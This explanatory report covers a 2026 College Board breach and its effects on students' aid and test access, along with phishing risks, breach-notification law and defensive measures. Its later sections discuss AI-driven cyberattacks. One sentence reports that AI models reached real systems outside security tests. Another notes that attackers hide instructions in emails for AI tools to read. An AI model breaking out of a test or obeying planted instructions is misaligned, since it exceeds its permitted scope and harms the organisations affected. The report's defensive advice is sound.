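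Mateo's main risk is losing the college's own grant, or getting the offer too late to use it. Suppose the college costs $80,000 a year, his family can pay $25,000 and he borrows $5,500 from the federal government, the usual limit for a first-year student who depends on his parents. The remaining $49,500 would have to come mostly from the college:

$80,000 − $25,000 − $5,500 = $49,500

Over four years, that is almost $200,000. A college that has admitted Mateo and knows about the outage would have little reason to refuse him the grant over a late form. Saying nothing would be riskier, because the office might conclude that he did not want aid.

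Outside scholarships are less predictable. A small programme may have a fixed sum to divide and a committee that meets on a fixed date, which could make it harder to wait. The mother who asked on the College Board's Facebook page when sign-ups would resume faced this problem, and her child would have needed to contact the scholarship programme as well as any colleges.

### The SAT on 5 December

According to Alonso, the December test was most high school seniors' last chance to take the SAT before applying for autumn 2027 entry. The previous test was on 7 November. A student who could not get into her account therefore had no convenient later date, though many colleges now let applicants leave out test scores.

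The account matters because students take the SAT on a computer, in a College Board app called Bluebook. They normally set up the exam and get an admission ticket in the app in the days before the test. The College Board probably told people to check their sign-in before they arrived partly for this reason, and partly because sign-in now involves one-time codes and students have to put their phones away for the test.

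The suspension of new sign-ups probably kept few people out of this test, since registration normally closes more than a week beforehand. Nobody appears to have published an account by the end of 5 December of how the day went for people who had lost access. Anyone who missed the test because of a disabled account should keep the College Board's emails and ask for a free transfer to a later date, though the College Board has not promised one.

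### Why fake emails are easier to believe now

A fraudster normally has to give people a reason to act on a fake password email, but here he only has to make it look like the College Board's real one. Students already expect an email about their passwords, they have heard that accounts were broken into, and some of them had an exam that Saturday.

The College Board tells people who are locked out to look for its email and "follow the instructions", which may teach some of them to trust any email that arrives. They can instead type the College Board's address into the browser, which works whether the email is real or fake.

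The one-time code does not solve this problem, because a fake page that collects Carly's password can collect her code too. The fraudster then enters both on the real website within a few seconds and signs in as her.

The outage also makes another kind of fake email plausible. Because some colleges are writing to applicants about how to send their documents, a fraudster could pose as an aid office and ask Carly for her parents' tax return "while CSS Profile is down". She should check any such request by signing in to the college's applicant website or phoning the aid office on a number from its own site.

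### Which protective steps are worth taking

It is still unknown whether the attackers took any tax data, so the steps below are precautions. The first three make sense for anyone with a College Board account. The other two are for families who submitted tax documents or Social Security numbers.

| Step | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Type CollegeBoard.org into the browser | A link to a fake sign-in page | An intruder who is already in the account |
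| Change the College Board password anywhere else it was in use | Someone trying the same password on other websites | Attacks that do not need the password |
| Secure the email account with a new password and a code | Someone reading reset links and one-time codes | A fake page that asks for the code |
| Freeze credit | Most new loans and credit cards in the person's name | Tax fraud and misuse of existing accounts |
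| Get an Identity Protection PIN from the tax authority | A false electronic tax return | Fraudulent loans |

Changing reused passwords matters most for someone who has typed the old one into a suspicious page.

To freeze their credit, each person must make a separate request to each of the three main US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, so Mateo and his two parents would have to make nine. The bureaus must lift a freeze within an hour of an online or phone request. The online service for Identity Protection PINs usually closes from mid-November until January, so most families will have to wait a few weeks for one.

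### When the law requires a notice

Every US state has a breach-notification law, and which one applies usually depends on where the affected person lives. A single breach at a national organisation can therefore create dozens of slightly different duties.

These laws typically apply when someone gets a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or the details needed to use a financial account. Encrypted data is usually exempt if the key is safe. Names and email addresses alone do not normally trigger them. If the account breach exposed nothing more, the College Board's emails to affected users may be voluntary.

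Breach-notice laws in Pennsylvania, New York and California also cover an email address or username combined with a password that opens an online account. An attacker who completed a password reset would have both. The College Board could argue that the password wasn't exposed because the attacker chose it, but the owner has still lost control of the account. It would be safer to treat the owners of those accounts as entitled to a notice.

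A tax return with unencrypted Social Security numbers is a much clearer case, though there can still be a dispute about what the intruder did with it. New York's law covers unauthorised access to information as well as taking it, while Pennsylvania's refers to "access and acquisition". If the vendor's logs show only that someone could have opened a file, a family in New York may have a stronger claim to a notice than Carly's family in Pittsburgh.

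The time limits vary too:

| State | Time limit for telling affected people |
|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Without unreasonable delay, with no fixed number of days for private organisations |
| New York | 30 days after discovering the breach |
| California | 30 days after discovering the breach or learning of it |
| Texas | 60 days after determining that the breach occurred |

If New York's period began on 26 November, when users complained about their passwords, it would end on 26 December. Police can ask for a delay, but since December 2024 New York has not allowed organisations extra time just because they are still working out the size of the breach. California still allows extra time for that reason.

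Some states also require free credit monitoring when a breach involves Social Security numbers. Pennsylvania requires 12 months, Massachusetts 18 and Connecticut 24. Monitoring alerts people to new activity in their credit files but does not prevent it, so a credit freeze is still worthwhile.

### Who must tell families about the vendor breach?

Under most state laws, a vendor that holds data for another organisation must tell that organisation about a breach. The organisation that owns the data must then tell the people affected. On the simplest reading, the unnamed vendor had to inform the College Board, and the College Board has to inform families if the attackers took information that the law covers.

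It is less clear who owns a tax return in IDOC. The College Board collects these documents on behalf of colleges, so it could argue that the colleges own them and that it is itself a vendor. The contracts may settle this. Organisations often agree that one of them will notify everyone affected, since otherwise Carly's family could get several letters about the same tax return.

A genuine letter might also come from a company the family has never heard of. Several states, including California and Maine, publish the breach notices they receive, so a family can check there before deciding a letter is a scam.

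### Do federal privacy rules apply?

The United States has no general federal law that requires organisations to tell people about a data breach. Two narrower federal laws come close to covering this case, but neither gives families much help.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects student records at schools and colleges that receive Education Department funding. It does not normally cover what a student gives the College Board directly, though its limits can still apply to records that a school shares with a contractor. It does not require a school to notify students after a breach. It also generally excludes applicants who never enrol, so it would not protect Carly's aid application at a college that rejects her.

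The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers financial institutions, including colleges that handle federal student aid. Under its Safeguards Rule, they must protect financial information and require their service providers to do the same. They must also report a breach of unencrypted information on 500 or more people within 30 days, but to the Federal Trade Commission, not to families. It is unclear whether the College Board is itself a financial institution under the law, because it processes aid applications but does not award the colleges' money. The colleges' duty to supervise their service providers may therefore be the more useful part of the rule here.

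### The 2024 settlement and possible lawsuits

In February 2024 the College Board agreed to pay $750,000 to settle findings by New York's attorney general and Education Department that it had unlawfully shared and sold students' information. It had collected the information when students took the PSAT, SAT and AP exams at school, then licensed it to colleges for recruitment. In 2019 alone, this affected more than 237,000 New York students.

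That case concerned deliberate sharing, so it is not evidence that the College Board's security was poor. But it shows that New York's student-privacy law, Education Law 2-d, can apply to the College Board when it works under contract with schools. The law also requires contractors to report a breach of student data to the schools within seven days. That requirement could apply to the account breach if the exposed details came from exams that students took through their schools. It would probably not apply to CSS Profile, which families fill in themselves.

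No lawsuit, attorney general's inquiry or formal state breach notice over the November attack appears to have become public by 5 December. That was only nine days after users first complained, and organisations often file state notices once they have counted the people affected.

Anyone who sues would have to show harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people seeking damages in federal court need a concrete injury, and that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself. A student whose name and email address leaked would probably struggle to meet that test. A parent whose identity was used to take out a fraudulent loan would have a stronger case, but would still need to connect the loan to this breach, which is difficult when the same Social Security number may have leaked before. A student who lost a grant because of the outage could state the exact amount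 lost, though the College Board would probably reply that the college could have accepted the form late.

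## Which defences would have limited the attack?

Giving the sign-up page less access to other systems and requiring an independent check before any password reset would probably have done the most to limit the account breach. Deleting old financial aid documents at the vendor would have reduced the damage however the attackers got in. These are inferences, because the College Board has not published the flaw or described the defences it already had.

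### The sign-up page

By testing the page as an attacker would, the College Board could have found the flaw first and closed this way in. One fault listed in the FBI's November alert is an insecure direct object reference, in which a visitor changes an identifying number in a request and the website returns someone else's record. To check for it, a tester creates two accounts, signs in to one and requests the other's details. Ordinary scanners often miss this fault because the website's reply looks normal, and only someone who knows the site's rules can tell that the first user should not have received it.

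Testing covers only the pages an organisation knows it has. In December the FBI advised organisations to list all their internet-facing applications, including employee systems, supplier portals and anything that separate departments have built. The College Board knew about its sign-up page for professionals, but that page presumably has far fewer users than the one for students and may have had less scrutiny.

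A limit on automated requests would have slowed the attackers. If the page let one visitor check 1,000 email addresses a minute, or 60,000 an hour, a limit of ten a minute would reduce that to 600 an hour. The attackers could get back to 60,000 by sending requests from 100 different internet addresses, so the page would also need an alert for unusual overall traffic. ThreatRoundup includes both limits and alerts in its summary of the official advice. Neither would help much if a single request could return thousands of records.

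### The account data

A sign-up page has to create accounts and check whether an email address is already in use, but it doesn't need to read the names on existing accounts, reset their passwords or open anything in CSS Profile. CISA recommends giving public-facing systems access only to the internal resources they need, a principle called least privilege. Under that rule, an attacker who took over the page could create fake accounts and learn which addresses were in use, but not much else.

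The attackers got further than that at the College Board, so either the page had more access than it needed or they found a second weakness behind it.

CISA also recommends segmentation, dividing a network so that a break-in in one part does not give access to the others. The College Board could keep one login for the SAT and CSS Profile but store aid applications in a separate system that runs its own check on every request. Separating systems that have shared data for years is slow and expensive, though, and can break connections that schools and colleges rely on.

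### The password reset

An independent check before a reset must rely on something the attacker cannot change. If he replaces the email address on Carly's account with his own, the reset link will go to him. The website could send a warning to her old address and block resets for 72 hours. It could also require a code sent to the phone number that was on the account before the change. A delay would be hard on a student who really had lost access to her email the day before an aid deadline, so she would need a way to reach a person who could help.

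None of these defences works if the flaw let the attackers write a new password straight into the account records. A stronger design keeps passwords in a separate service that checks the user's code itself before changing a password. An attacker would then have to break into that service as well as the sign-up page.

The College Board could also limit what a stolen account reveals. Families need to upload tax returns to IDOC, but they rarely need to download them again. If IDOC showed only the file name after an upload, an intruder in Carly's account could not read her father's tax return there.

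### The vendor's store

Separate credentials for each supplier would have helped if the attackers moved between the College Board and the vendor through a shared login or a data connection, two of the possible links between the breaches. Each credential would work for only one task, such as sending applications, and expire soon after it was issued. The FBI similarly recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions for programs that exchange data.

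Old credentials can be as dangerous as broad ones. According to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool*, the security company Barracuda had stopped working with a supplier but never cancelled the supplier's credential. Criminals using ARTEX found it exposed and used it to reach the store of credentials that Barracuda uses to collect data from its customers' systems. Barracuda's logs were not detailed enough to rule out that the criminals had opened the store, so the company replaced all its customer credentials.

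Deleting old applications limits what attackers can take however they got in, because they cannot copy a document that has been deleted. If a vendor receives 300,000 applications a year and keeps them for five years, a thief could take up to 1.5 million. The breach came to light about eight weeks after the new form opened, so if the vendor had deleted each year's applications before the next season, it would have held only about eight weeks of applications.

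Colleges need some records for longer to handle appeals and audits, and federal rules generally require them to keep student aid records for at least three years. But colleges receive their own copies, so the vendor has less reason to keep another set. How long the vendor keeps them is not public.

### What the one-time codes block

The College Board now sends one-time codes by email or text message. These codes would have kept out an attacker who had only changed Carly's password. They also protect people who reuse a password that criminals have stolen elsewhere.

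An emailed code is weaker than a texted one because the reset link goes to the same inbox. Criminals can still intercept texted codes through SIM swapping, in which they persuade a phone company to move a customer's number to a phone they control. This takes some effort for each victim, so it is a bigger danger to a financial aid director than to most students.

A passkey replaces a password with two matching cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the user's phone, computer or password manager holds the private one. When Carly signs in, the website sends her device a random number. She unlocks the private key with a fingerprint or PIN, and her device uses it to sign the number. The website then checks the signature with the public key.

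Carly never types a secret, so she cannot give one away. Her browser also ties the passkey to the real website's address and will not use it on a fake page. Security agencies therefore call passkeys "phishing-resistant". Someone who steals the College Board's list of public keys cannot sign in with them either.

| Attacker's position | Email code | Text code | Passkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the password | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, if the account no longer accepts passwords |
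| Can read the user's email | Not blocked | Blocked, unless email can change the phone number | Blocked, unless email can replace the passkey |
| Runs a fake sign-in page | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Controls the website's account system | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |

The last row matters most because the attackers reportedly came through a flaw in the website rather than the sign-in page. With enough control over the account system, they could have added their own passkey or phone number. Better sign-in methods would not have protected the vendor's files either, unless the attackers used a login to reach them.

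Passkeys would also be awkward for some families. Carly's parents use her login to fill in the CSS Profile, so they would need to share her passkey through a password manager or add their own. A student who loses her phone needs another way to log in, and if that is an emailed link, the account is again only as safe as her email. The College Board could reasonably start by requiring passkeys for its own staff, test coordinators and college aid offices, whose accounts give access to other people's records, and make them optional for students.

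### What the FBI and CISA advise

The FBI's November alert singled out self-service portals and supplier systems, and the first complaints from users came 13 days later. That gave the College Board enough time to check one sign-up page, but probably not to separate old systems or renegotiate what a vendor stores.

In its December announcement, the FBI advised organisations to block access to administrators' controls from the open internet. It also recommended first fixing weaknesses that could lead to sensitive data, rather than following a general severity ranking. By that standard, a minor fault in a sign-up page could be urgent if the page connects to financial aid records.

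The FBI also recommends that organisations prevent their own AI tools from changing records or making payments without a person's approval, because attackers can hide instructions in an email or invoice that such a tool reads. A college that uses AI to summarise the special circumstances families describe in their aid applications would need the same safeguard.

CISA dated its guidance 30 November, four days after users noticed the account breach. It tells organisations to:

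- take systems off the internet where possible and install security updates promptly, starting with the most dangerous flaws;
- adopt phishing-resistant sign-in and remove older methods;
- copy logs to a separate, protected system, and watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic;
- decide in advance who may shut a system down, and rehearse doing it.

CISA's suggested rehearsals include an attack on a public-facing system and the takeover of user identities, which is close to what the College Board has described. FBI director Kash Patel publicised the bureau's six-step Countershift programme on 1 December, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026). It aims partly to get reports of possible intrusions to investigators faster.

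### Does AI change the defences?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that established defences still work. It said attacks using agentic frameworks had risen markedly since September and were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency as concluding that good practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen".

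The NCSC handles serious incidents across the UK, so this is good evidence about the attacks of that autumn. But it concerns what organisations could prevent if they did everything well, which few do. The agency's title, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describes the difficulty. Organisations could once leave a forgotten key or badly protected page in place for years, but an AI agent may now find it in minutes.

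A test published a week later makes the conclusion seem less likely to hold in future. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which followed many good practices and had no deliberately planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes, and the median cost was $168.

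The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error gave the models more access than intended. Even so, the NCSC expects freely available models to reach similar ability during 2027. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, still recommends familiar measures but on a much shorter timetable, with internet-facing systems patched within hours instead of days.

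### Three hours against several weeks

Most organisations are much slower than that. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in its 2024 investigations had been inside a network for a median of 11 days before anyone noticed. The fastest reported ARTEX attacks gained privileged access in under three hours. Noisy attacks may be easier to notice than those in Mandiant's sample, but an alarm is of little use against an attack that fast if nobody reads it until the next morning.

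Arve Kjoelen, Barracuda's security chief, drew the same lesson from his company's breach. He warned, according to TechSpot, that defenders who depend on spotting an attack and then responding will often be too late. The FBI therefore recommends that systems automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected computers, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards.

Automatic shutdowns can also do harm. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports the view of David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that an attacker loses little when an attack fails, while a mistaken defence can disable the system it was meant to protect. He suggests judging automation partly by how many people it affects and how easily staff can reverse it. Pausing password resets for an hour after a sudden surge would pass that test on most days, though perhaps not on the morning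 of an SAT. Closing CSS Profile just before a deadline would fail it, so a person should make that decision.

Patching is slower still. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the known flaws it tracked in internet-facing network devices, and took a median of 32 days to do so. The length of an intrusion matters less here than how often attackers come looking. In an invented example, attackers have a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw on any day. Over 32 days, the chance that they find it is:

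1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28 per cent

If cheap AI agents raise the daily chance to 10 per cent, the risk over 32 days is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.9³²). The organisation would have to repair the flaw in three days to bring the risk back to about 27 per cent.

These patching figures cover products that many organisations buy. If the College Board wrote its own sign-up page, as seems likely, no supplier would have warned it about the flaw or provided a patch.

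### Using AI to find flaws first

Software makers are already finding flaws much faster with AI. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Each update gives customers more work, and the NCSC has told them to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave".

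An organisation can use AI agents to test a copy of its own website for security weaknesses before each new version goes live. Lin and colleagues have shown that such agents can compete with professional testers, and a few hundred dollars a run would be a small cost for an organisation with the College Board's income. The copy should contain invented student records. It should also have no connection to real systems, because models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems outside the test during security tests in summer 2026.

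Chismon argues that AI suits attackers better than defenders because an attack has a clear measure of success, while defence often has none. Finding flaws is a partial exception, because a tester with two accounts can check whether the first can read the second's details. Repairing the flaw is harder to automate because someone has to check that teachers can still sign up afterwards. An AI agent that found the College Board's flaw on the day before Thanksgiving would have helped only if someone had been available that day to fix the page or take it offline.
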